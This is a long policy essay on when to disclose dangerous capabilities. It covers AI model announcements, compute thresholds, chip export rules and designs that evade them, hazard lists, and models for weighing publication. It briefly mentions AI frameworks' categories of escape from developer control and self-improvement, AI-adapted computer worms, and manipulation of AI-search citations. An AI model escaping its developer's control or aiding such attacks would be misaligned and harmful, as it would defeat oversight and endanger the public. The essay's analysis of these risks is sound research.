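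Other causes could explain every case, and none has a private record like Zawahiri's message. Close timing is weak evidence here because all the large AI companies were improving at the same skill in the same months. The announcement probably changed how quickly some of these organisations acted and how they justified it, but there is little sign that it persuaded any of them to start.

Zhou's speech still matters because he gives a motive in it. If 360's budget papers ever became public, a request that cited Mythos to justify spending more than the company had planned would be much better evidence than the speech.

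### What silence would have cost

Anthropic could have told a few software makers about the flaws privately and never mentioned the model. That would have weakened Zhou's speech and left the IDC analysts with no partner list to criticise. But more than fifty organisations were involved, and internal documents about the new class of models leaked anyway. Secrecy would also have left companies outside the programme with no reason to hurry.

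Suppose a rival will reach the same ability in seven months, and defenders need twelve months to repair their systems once they know about the danger. If the company says nothing, repairs begin only when the rival appears, so everyone is exposed for twelve months. If it secretly helps fifty partners start repairs now, they are exposed for five months and everyone else for twelve. If it also announces the danger publicly, and the rival hurries and finishes a month early, the partners are exposed for six months instead of five, and everyone else who heeds the warning is exposed for six instead of twelve.

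This assumes that outsiders can make repairs as fast as partners, which is optimistic because outsiders don't have the model. It also assumes that the rival would have tried to build a similar model anyway. If the rival tried only because of the announcement, silence would have left nobody exposed. The record of 360 and OpenAI suggests that the main competitors were already trying.

Some AI companies already stay silent about their strongest models. In November 2026, Axios reported that leading companies had models much stronger than any they had released. A report like this may be worse than an announcement. Rivals learn that better models are possible, which is most of what they could learn from Anthropic's announcement in April, but nobody tells defenders which systems to repair first or gives them a tool to do it.

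If a company never announces a model, outsiders also lose the chance to check whether rumours exaggerate it. Epoch AI could correct the public picture of Mythos because Anthropic and its partners had published results, and the curl maintainers could say that the model had found almost nothing for them. Barnes of METR wanted outsiders to measure models partly for this reason. Government restrictions on release don't solve the problem because, as Chatham House points out, they don't slow the development of stronger models. They may even encourage silence if companies find that announcing a danger leads to a ban.

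Keeping a model secret also denies voters and legislators a say. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argue that technology of this kind "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". They were complaining about a model whose existence, dangers and main users Anthropic had made public. If a model were secret, people outside the company would not know there was a decision to dispute.

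### Choosing what to announce

A company should have patches, access, a list of precautions or similar help ready for defenders on the day it announces a dangerous model. It can also ask an independent tester to confirm the main claim before the announcement, and publish the claim with its margin of error. For Mythos, an estimate of "about seven months ahead, perhaps three or thirteen" would have informed officials better than a count of flaws, and would have made the model seem less miraculous.

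The company should leave out claims about which country is ahead. Flaws in common software endanger Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, and sharing fixes with everyone weakens the argument that excluded countries must build their own Mythos. The company should also publish who has access and whether they may use the model for attacks. Anthropic did not include the NSA in its public list of partners, so readers who thought Glasswing was purely defensive were missing relevant information.

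A company that keeps a model secret can still tell a regulator and an outside evaluator what the model can do, how staff are using it and who could steal it. The three can agree on a date for a public statement, which can leave out scores and methods. If an attack used an ability the company had already seen in its own model, that would show the company had waited too long. After a public announcement, the company should look for rivals that cite the model when they ask for funding, and for patches that remain uninstalled while other developers catch up.

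## Proposing a regulatory threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities

Unlike an announcement such as Anthropic's, which influences rivals only if they believe it, a legal limit affects companies whether or not they believe in the danger behind it, because crossing it costs them money. Some will therefore design products that stop just short of it. Readers can also infer from limits and lists which technologies a government values most, as some say Ishii did from the Geneva Protocol.

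### Counting the computation used in training

Several laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which AI models need the most supervision. Epoch AI calls this a useful proxy for what a model can do, and developers can estimate it before they start. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For most language models, a short formula is close enough:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

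Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

PPC Land describes a model from the European Commission's guidelines with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure. That is less than a hundredth of the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer who wanted to stay below it could stop at 16 trillion.

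A developer can also multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical paper, uses this method to estimate 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its larger model. That is about 2.2 times what the developer would have got by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of top speed. Both figures are far below the European limit, but a model close to the limit could fall on either side of it depending on the assumption.

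| Rule | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked |

In Europe, developers of models above the limit must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, both American states count later fine-tuning and original training toward the limit, and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. New York first planned to cover smaller models trained to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version dropped this clause. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such thresholds ignore inference, the computation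 a model uses when it answers questions or does work.

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured this kind of avoidance in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found that far more firms had 49 employees than 50, although the number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. They estimated that the laws impose a burden on firms equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

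Some of these firms only appeared to be below the threshold. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared different official records and found that firms just above it often under-reported their workforce. A regulator that relies on developers' own estimates of computation could have the same problem.

A threshold mainly influences developers that would otherwise end up slightly above it. Suppose crossing a threshold costs an AI developer $10 million in legal and safety work. A developer planning to exceed it by 5% might gain only $2 million from the extra training, so it stays below the threshold. A developer planning to train at three times the threshold might lose $200 million by staying below it, so it pays the $10 million.

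### Whether AI developers stop below the line

The largest developers have trained models above the European limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number of such models at around 20, and Epoch AI has since identified 33. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5.

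GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, but the American limit doesn't seem to be the reason. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, President Trump had already revoked the federal order and neither state had enacted its law. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an economic explanation. New methods of training models to reason let developers cut initial training computation about tenfold for the same performance. Applying these methods to a larger model would have taken too long, because OpenAI's rivals were catching up.

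The growth of inference also has an economic explanation. Customers pay for agents' work, so companies would want the capacity to run AI agents even without any law. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold across the industry in the year to November 2026, while the industry's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* shows how developers could use inference and similar techniques to escape regulation, but it predicts avoidance rather than measuring it.

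A test like the French one would need many more models and better figures. Suppose four models fall within 20% of the limit and three of them are below it. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, three or more would be below it about 31% of the time. A better test would compare developers who sell in Europe with those who don't, before and after the European duties began in August 2025. If only those who sell in Europe began stopping just below 10²⁵, the law would be the likely cause.

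### Chips built to fit the rules

The evidence of avoidance is much stronger for AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once. eeNews Europe gives the limits as 600 trillion simple operations per second and 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Both speeds matter because AI developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

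Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two speeds. It cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and began selling the result as the A800 in November 2022. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the A800 "always meets the U.S. government's clear test". Nvidia later made a similar version of the newer H100, called the H800.

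This is better evidence than almost any private letter because the company admitted what it was doing, acted within weeks, and made a product that matched the rule exactly. It also had no other obvious reason to slow down its best chip for one country.

In October 2023 the government closed the gap. SemiAnalysis explains that the new rule dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance, a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. The old limit of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second became 600 × 8, or 4,800. The rule also limited performance per unit of chip area to stop manufacturers from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones and connecting them.

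Nvidia had samples of three more chips within about three weeks of the rule change. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described them as "perfectly straddling the line". One of them, the H20, was much weaker than the banned H100 at the arithmetic that the rule measured, but more than 20% faster at running language models because Nvidia had given it fast memory, which the rule did not count. The short interval suggests that Nvidia had prepared for the change before the government announced it.

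The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek might have found other chips, but Nvidia's redesign gave it a legal supply of very good ones. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall below the limits in the 2022 controls, so that it could keep buying American equipment.

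American policy then changed several times. In 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20, then allowed them in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% fee. Pillsbury reports that a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. A November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Running at a typical 40% of top speed, that many chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trump administration moves to block China from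 indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) adds that data centres must identify their users.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Some might do so to keep better records, others to stay under the limit. The government also extended its licence requirements to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

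### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to make what it can no longer buy. The best evidence comes from an earlier rule, which the United States proposed in 2006 to restrict 77 categories of goods with military uses. The final rule, which took effect in 2007, dropped 18 of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

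Imports of the restricted goods from America fell by about 90%. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% relative to the comparison group, and their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled. The comparison is good but imperfect, because American officials removed goods that had less military value or that China could buy elsewhere. Patent applications also don't show that the suppliers had developed working products.

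Governments also commonly restrict trade by naming companies. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing Chinese firms raised their research intensity by about 17% the following year. Researchers usually measure intensity as a share of sales, so it can rise when a firm shrinks. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) finds that listing cut revenue by 58%. If both results applied to the same firm, its research spending would have fallen by about half. The two studies used different samples, so this calculation shows only that higher intensity doesn't necessarily mean higher spending. Other economists have found that sanctions reduced Chinese firms' patents, mainly because American inventors stopped working with those firms.

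The controls since 2022 lack a comparison as good as the one for 2007. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls clearly accelerated Chinese self-reliance. Chinese firms had about 10 to 15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls and 35% by 2025. But China had already adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the industry, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. The most convincing part of the argument is that the threat of losing foreign supplies gave Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips, which they had avoided for years because foreign ones were better.

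China's state investment funds allow a rough estimate of the extra money. The first, in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, raised 204 billion, or 47% more. At the same growth rate, the third would have raised about 300 billion in 2024. It raised 344 billion ($47.5 billion), which was about $6 billion above the trend. Two funds are too few to establish a reliable trend, and American restrictions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei may already have enlarged the second. Even so, attributing the whole $47.5 billion to the controls would be a mistake.

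Most of this extra investment was a response to losing supplies, and a secret ban would have prompted it too once orders stopped arriving. But a published list can also help officials decide where to spend. In September 2020 Bai Chunli, then head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would turn the list of technologies America was withholding into its own list of research tasks. His examples included lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. CSIS says a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an advanced lithography machine. The inability to buy such machines would be enough to explain that project, but Bai's remark is unusually direct evidence of how a Chinese planner read American policy.

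### The Pentagon's list and China's chokepoints

In November 1984 the American Defense Department published its Militarily Critical Technologies List, which had been secret since officials first compiled it in 1980. *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* (Halloran, 1984) reports that the list covered twenty broad kinds of know-how and that its specific items included artificial intelligence. The department said secrecy had alarmed universities about how much the list covered and had made it less useful. Companies and researchers could hardly help keep technologies from the Soviet Union without knowing which ones the department considered critical.

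The Soviet Union already had its own list of Western technology to acquire, although a list for exporters could also guide Soviet buyers. Two years before the exporters' list became public, Congressional Research Service (1982) described Soviet intelligence services with orders to obtain export-controlled Western technology. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, an American government report, ranks American defence contractors by how often the Soviets had identified them as sources of needed technology. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave France thousands of documents on this programme in 1981 and 1982. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the Americans used the Soviet requests to supply deliberately faulty products.

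The published list may still have confirmed some Soviet priorities, but it left out cryptography, nuclear power and the military reason for each entry, so a buyer would learn that the Pentagon cared about a technology but not which weapon it would improve. By 2004 readers had to register for a restricted version, according to DTIC's *Militarily Critical Technologies List*. The list's influence eventually faded because nobody maintained it. DefenceTalk reports that the Pentagon cut its funding in 2011 and updates stopped.

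In April 2018, days after the United States banned ZTE from buying American parts, the newspaper of the Chinese science ministry began a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China had to import. The series was meant to persuade Chinese readers to invest in these technologies, but American officials could also learn from it where export controls would hurt China. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University published an analysis of it in English in 2022. There is little sign that American officials needed the series to choose their targets, since they had begun pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which only one company in the world made.

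### Seven experiments of concern

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) lists seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before anyone does or publishes them, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a disease spread more easily. The report, by a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, describes the outcomes of these experiments but gives no methods.

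The main users were officials and research institutions. The American government's 2012 review policy adopted a similar set of seven effects but applied them only to fifteen named germs and toxins. A scientist could therefore intentionally or unintentionally avoid review by working on an unlisted germ. The SARS virus was not on the list, although it had killed hundreds of people in 2003. A revision in 2024 covered many more germs.

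No weapons programme is publicly known to have used the seven categories. A state would have learned little from them, since Soviet scientists had pursued several of the same aims decades earlier. A small group without experts might have got more ideas from the list, but would still have lacked the skill to do any of the experiments.

### A catalogue of attacker behaviour

In 2013 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, began recording how intruders behave inside computer networks. It published the catalogue, ATT&CK, in 2015. ATT&CK sorts techniques by the intruder's purpose, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. MITRE draws most entries from reports of real attacks.

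Security teams use a public catalogue of attack techniques to find gaps in their defences. If a company can detect sixty out of a hundred techniques that its likely attackers use, it can spend next on detecting the other forty. Testers imitate known groups by following their entries, and investigators in different companies can describe an attack in the same terms. Attackers can read the catalogue too, but the entries mostly describe what other attackers have already done. Unskilled attackers probably gain the most, as they do from published exploits.

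ATT&CK has had a clearer influence on the companies that sell security products. In 2018, MITRE began publishing tests of these products against its catalogue, and sellers advertise their results, which gives them a reason to detect the listed techniques as the tests present them, even if a customer would benefit more from fewer false alarms. The tests mostly steer investment toward defence, though a high score can mislead a buyer about how well the product protects them.

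### Categories in AI companies' frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each would require. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, tracked four: cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, persuasion, and acting autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and replaced autonomy with AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind has used similar categories, and in 2025 it added harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped.

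Company staff use the categories to decide what to test and when to add safeguards. Lawmakers have adopted them too. California's law covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by AI without human oversight, and escape from a developer's control. These categories overlap heavily with the companies' lists. The European code of practice for large models lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Governments, too, might therefore have paid less attention to an ability that the first few companies had left out.

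Self-improvement is the category most like a product plan. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" level at a model that is as useful to each of its researchers as a very capable mid-career engineer. Six months later, the company announced its goal of an AI research intern. Companies had obvious commercial reasons to automate research, so the framework probably didn't give OpenAI the idea. More likely, OpenAI wrote down the danger because it already intended to build the capability.

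Investors may still read a danger level as a milestone, as they could with the threshold in Anthropic's share prospectus. A framework can discourage this reading by stating what the company must do at each level, including delaying a release, and what that is likely to cost.

### Designing a threshold or list

A ranking shortens an attacker's search, so authors should publish one only if defenders need it, as defenders with small budgets may. As a compromise, a centre run by MITRE offers a calculator that lets each organisation rank ATT&CK techniques for its own systems. Someone listing national vulnerabilities could likewise publish the entries alphabetically and give the ranking to the people who have to fix them.

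Regulators need specific limits so that companies know whether they are breaking the law, but specific limits are also easier to design around. A rule that applies when a product exceeds either of two limits is harder to avoid than the 2022 chip rule, which required both. The measure should also include whatever customers value, which for the H20 was memory speed. In Europe, the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, so a developer gains less by stopping just short of that number. Lists of broad effects tend to last longer than lists of named items, as the seven experiments outlasted the fifteen germs.

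A binding rule has to be public, but its author can keep some of the reasoning restricted, as the Pentagon did. The author should explain the danger well enough for critics to challenge it, but leave out the scenarios that show which item would help an attacker most. Secret criteria would let officials favour particular companies without anyone noticing.

Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. It also says that a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended raising the European limit to 10²⁶ with periodic reviews. At that rate of growth, a tenfold increase in the limit lasts only about 20 months. Regulators should therefore decide in advance who can change the number and on what evidence. If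 revisions are slow, companies that expect tighter export limits can stockpile chips before the new limits take effect.

The clearest sign that developers are avoiding a threshold is a product whose maker advertises that it falls just below the limit. Another would be a cluster of models just under the limit, but a regulator can see a cluster only if it collects figures from developers who stay below the limit. It could ask for a confidential report from anyone who uses more than half the limit, and audit a few. For a list, the warning sign is a budget request that cites an entry as a reason to build the capability. If the request comes from a country the list was meant to restrain, the author should find out whether planners there learned something new from the entry or only used it to justify a project they already wanted.

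## Estimating the net effect and choosing what to publish

Before publishing a list, an author has to guess how many readers it will steer and how much it will help defenders, because budget requests that cite the list can only appear afterward. A rough estimate of the net effect shows which guess matters more.

### A worked estimate for a general warning

Suppose a think tank wants to warn that AI may soon be able to do some dangerous task, without naming methods or targets. The harm from steering readers is roughly:

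cost = capable readers × chance of moving each × chance of success × months gained × chance they would not have had the idea anyway × harm per month

All the numbers below are invented.

1. Twenty organisations have the money and skill to build the capability, and the warning has a 2% chance of persuading each one to try. On average it persuades 0.4 organisations.
2. An attempt has a 25% chance of success, which gives 0.1 successful attempts.
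3. Each success comes six months sooner than it otherwise would, which gives 0.6 organisation-months of acceleration. One organisation-month means that one organisation has the capability for one extra month.
4. There is an 80% chance that an organisation would have had the idea just as soon without the warning. Only the other 20% counts, which leaves 0.12 organisation-months.

The last two steps can easily count the same thing twice. The six months should be the gain for an organisation that would otherwise have started later, not an average that already includes those that would have started anyway.

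If the warning also has a 10% chance of bringing a defence 12 months sooner, it brings that defence forward by 1.2 months on average. Earlier regulation would count in the same way.

The benefit of publishing is measured in months of earlier defence and the harm in organisation-months, so the two can't be compared directly, even though the first number is ten times the second. An organisation-month could mean a careful company testing the capability in a locked laboratory or a criminal gang using it. A month of earlier defence could protect every hospital in a country or one firm's customers. Let *H* be the harm from one organisation-month and *D* the harm that one month of earlier defence prevents. Publishing does more good than harm when 1.2*D* is greater than 0.12*H*, which means *H* must be less than ten times *D*. If nobody would have had the idea anyway, *H* must be less than twice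 *D*.

*D* depends on when the danger arrives. Having a detector ready in 2028 instead of 2029 prevents no additional harm if nobody can attack before 2030. *H* should include the small chance that the most dangerous of the twenty organisations is the one that succeeds.

Restraint is easier to compare with what the warning adds, because both are measured in organisation-months. Suppose five organisations are already building the capability, each with a 25% chance of success, and the warning has a 4% chance of persuading each to stop for a year. That prevents 0.6 organisation-months on average, five times what the warning adds. But organisations that heed warnings are probably more careful than those that warnings attract, so each month of their restraint may prevent less harm than an added month causes.

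### How far to trust the answer

The result is very sensitive to two of the guesses. If the chance of moving each reader could be between 0.2% and 20%, and the chance that they would have had the idea anyway between 50% and 95%, the downside ranges from 0.003 to 3 organisation-months. Publishing would then break even at a value of *H* somewhere between 0.4 and 400 times *D*. A reviewer should spend most of the available time on those two guesses, by asking likely readers what they already plan and checking what is already in print.

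The estimate also leaves out knock-on effects. A reader who gains two months now will reach each later milestone only two months sooner, even in a field that improves exponentially. But the gain grows if early success attracts investors or frightens a rival into starting. For a warning about another country, the rival's reaction could be most of the harm.

### The same estimate for a ranked list

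Now suppose the think tank wants to publish a ranking of the most vulnerable targets. Small groups can use it too, so more readers could act on it, and fewer of them would have worked out the contents for themselves. The numbers for this case are also invented.

| | General warning | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Capable readers | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of moving each | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of success | 25% | 20% |
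| Months gained | 6 | 12 |
| Chance they would not have had the idea anyway | 20% | 60% |
| Organisation-months added | 0.12 | 21.6 |
| Months of earlier defence | 10% × 12 = 1.2 | 30% × 12 = 3.6 |
| Break-even value of *H* ÷ *D* | 10 | 0.17 |

The list helps defenders three times as much as the warning but adds 180 times as many organisation-months. Although a small group would probably do less harm in a month than a large organisation, publishing would make sense only if *H* were less than a sixth of *D*.

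The think tank could instead brief the people who run the targets privately. If this lowers the chance of an earlier defence only from 30% to 25%, the defence still arrives three months sooner on average. Attackers would then benefit only if somebody leaked the list.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues consider a secret that each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping. They say the chance of a leak is 60% if 100 people know it, but that is the chance that nobody leaks. The chance of a leak is 39%. Their figure of 92% for 500 people is correct. If the think tank briefs 100 people and a leak makes the whole list public, the expected loss is about 8.5 organisation-months, and the briefing breaks even when *H* is about a third of *D*. If it briefs twenty people, the chance of a leak falls to about 10% and the expected loss to about two organisation-months,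 so the briefing breaks even when *H* is about 1.5 times *D*.

If *H* and *D* are equal, the think tank should therefore publish the warning and give the ranking to about twenty people. This assumes that twenty people can repair nearly as much as a hundred could. If they can't, the smaller briefing also loses some of its benefit.

### Whom a restriction delays

Restricting a document delays only people who have no other way to learn what is in it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies this to AI models that anyone can download. If a group finds substitutes for a model at a steady rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Releasing the model adds to the group's abilities only if it has no substitute.

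In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, attackers have an 82% chance of still lacking the capability and defenders a 22% chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'. If the rates were swapped, release would favour defenders by the same factor. The same reasoning applies to a document, though an idea is easier to rediscover than a model. Authors can use it to follow Lewis and colleagues' advice to choose the form of disclosure that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones.

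A head start helps defenders only if they can act in time. Commey imagines a case where, on average, defenders need two years to deploy a protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, with a public release after one year. The defenders are ready before both the attackers and the release only 11% of the time. Delaying the release indefinitely hardly helps, because the attackers usually find a substitute first. If the defenders also needed only three months, they would succeed about half the time. An author planning a delay should therefore ask defenders how fast they can act before deciding how long to wait.

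Commey also shows how much an analyst's assumptions can influence a calculation like this. Keeping a model under controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of the cases tested when the inputs varied within narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide. Reviewers should agree on their ranges before anyone calculates a result.

### When several people could publish

Even a careful estimate may not determine whether a finding gets published if other people have the same finding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everyone. Some overestimate the step's value and others underestimate it. If each acts alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so the group takes too many harmful steps. They call this the unilateralist's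 curse.

If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of wrongly publishing, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten people and a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that ending nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

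They offer three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for everyone who has the finding to compare their evidence and reasoning. But these people may not know who the others are, they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the finding may itself be dangerous. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* adds that current scientific incentives discourage researchers from getting advice early.

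A researcher can also correct for the curse on their own. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A researcher can likewise imagine that everyone else with the finding has decided against publishing, and ask whether publishing still seems right. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of a step and people's errors in estimating it each have a standard deviation of one unit. If two people could take the step, each should go ahead only if they estimate its value at more than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold is one unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticises the common belief that the curse affects any group whose members can act alone, since people who allow for their own fallibility avoid much of it.

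The third remedy is to let the group decide. Its members can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote or, if they cannot communicate, each predict how a vote would go. If ten people each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong is about one in 7,000. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken analysis, a vote is no better than one person's opinion. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss whether people affected by the decision should have a vote, even if they could not publish the finding themselves.

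### One cautious person can block useful work

It is just as easy to block a useful paper by mistake. If ten reviewers can each veto a paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful one, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

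Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against a norm of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction.

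The objection is strongest when an individual exposes something an institution wants to hide, as Ellsberg did. It therefore supports publishing evidence of a danger more strongly than publishing instructions for creating it. A sensible rule would let reviewers restrict a warning only if a majority agrees, and would let nobody release dangerous methods on their own authority.

### Comparing the forms of release

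| Form | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Outside criticism, and defenders the author doesn't know about | Nobody can take it back |
| Omitted details | Methods that unskilled attackers lack | Experts fill the gaps, and investors may need only the main claim |
| Vetted access | Sensitive data that outsiders still need to check | Slow or biased vetting keeps out critics |
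| Private briefing | A head start for people who can repair the problem | Somebody leaks it, or officials ignore it |
| Delay | Time for a defence that is already under way | Attackers find the same thing, or defenders waste the time |
| Withholding | Details with no use in defence | Somebody rediscovers them, or errors go uncorrected |

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and charities, recommends restrictions only in the rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. It also recommends that authors focus on what their own paper adds to existing abilities and cite earlier work on broader dangers. For example, an author who slightly improves face recognition need not repeat everything others have said about surveillance. Asking what a paper adds is close to asking the counterfactual question in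 the estimate.

*Inoculating science* is stricter about citations. It deliberately omits them from one paragraph because each link to a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier to find. The two positions suit different material. Surveillance is so familiar that another citation changes very little, but a link to an obscure laboratory method could save an attacker months of searching.

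Partnership on AI recognises that a list of possible misuses could become a "roadmap" for malicious readers. It suggests that authors still write the list for reviewers but cut parts of it before publication. It also warns reviewers not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors disclose, since authors would then learn to hide them. Dangerous research should go to a separate panel from several disciplines, because ordinary peer reviewers are chosen to judge whether the work is sound.

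Omitting details is probably the easiest restriction to apply. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes malicious software that AI can adapt as it spreads. The researchers left out some operational details, told the Canadian government about their results and promised to release their test environment. They wanted to let other scientists judge whether the threat was real without making such software easier to build.

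*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which covers manipulation of the sources that AI search engines cite, similarly publishes measurements but withholds the templates for generating content. The researchers gave three reasons: companies already sell such manipulation, defenders need the measurements to set priorities, and nobody could judge how serious the problem is without them. The first reason is persuasive because the researchers had studied that market. But a manipulator who can already buy the service may still learn from the measurements which platforms work best, so the second reason needs evidence that defenders will use the measurements.

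Withholding details can also become a substitute for helping defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half of the papers withheld their code or prompts, and the review found no other concrete countermeasure in those papers. An author who removes an attack script should also tell defenders how to stop the attack.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests separating the evidence for a claim from the means of using it. Drug companies, for example, publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. Vetted access to the withheld material can make up for its absence if independent experts use it. The same paper examined ten studies of AI alignment (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend) and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten is a small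 sample, but an author shouldn't assume that critics will volunteer.

Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers who delay publishing a finding put a dated copy in an encrypted private store, with a statement of why they held it back. They would publish it when another team publishes a similar finding, or decide after a set period whether to publish. Robert Hooke used a similar method in the seventeenth century when he first announced his law of springs as an anagram. The dated copy removes some of the fear of losing credit that made Joliot refuse to wait in 1939. But the second team would still share the credit, and somebody has to decide whether the two findings are similar enough to trigger publication.

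Wasil and colleagues also point out that an author can publish a withheld finding later but cannot withdraw a published one. That is a good reason to wait for an answer that is coming soon, such as a defender's estimate of how long a repair will take, but not to wait indefinitely, because later publication cannot protect people who have already been harmed.

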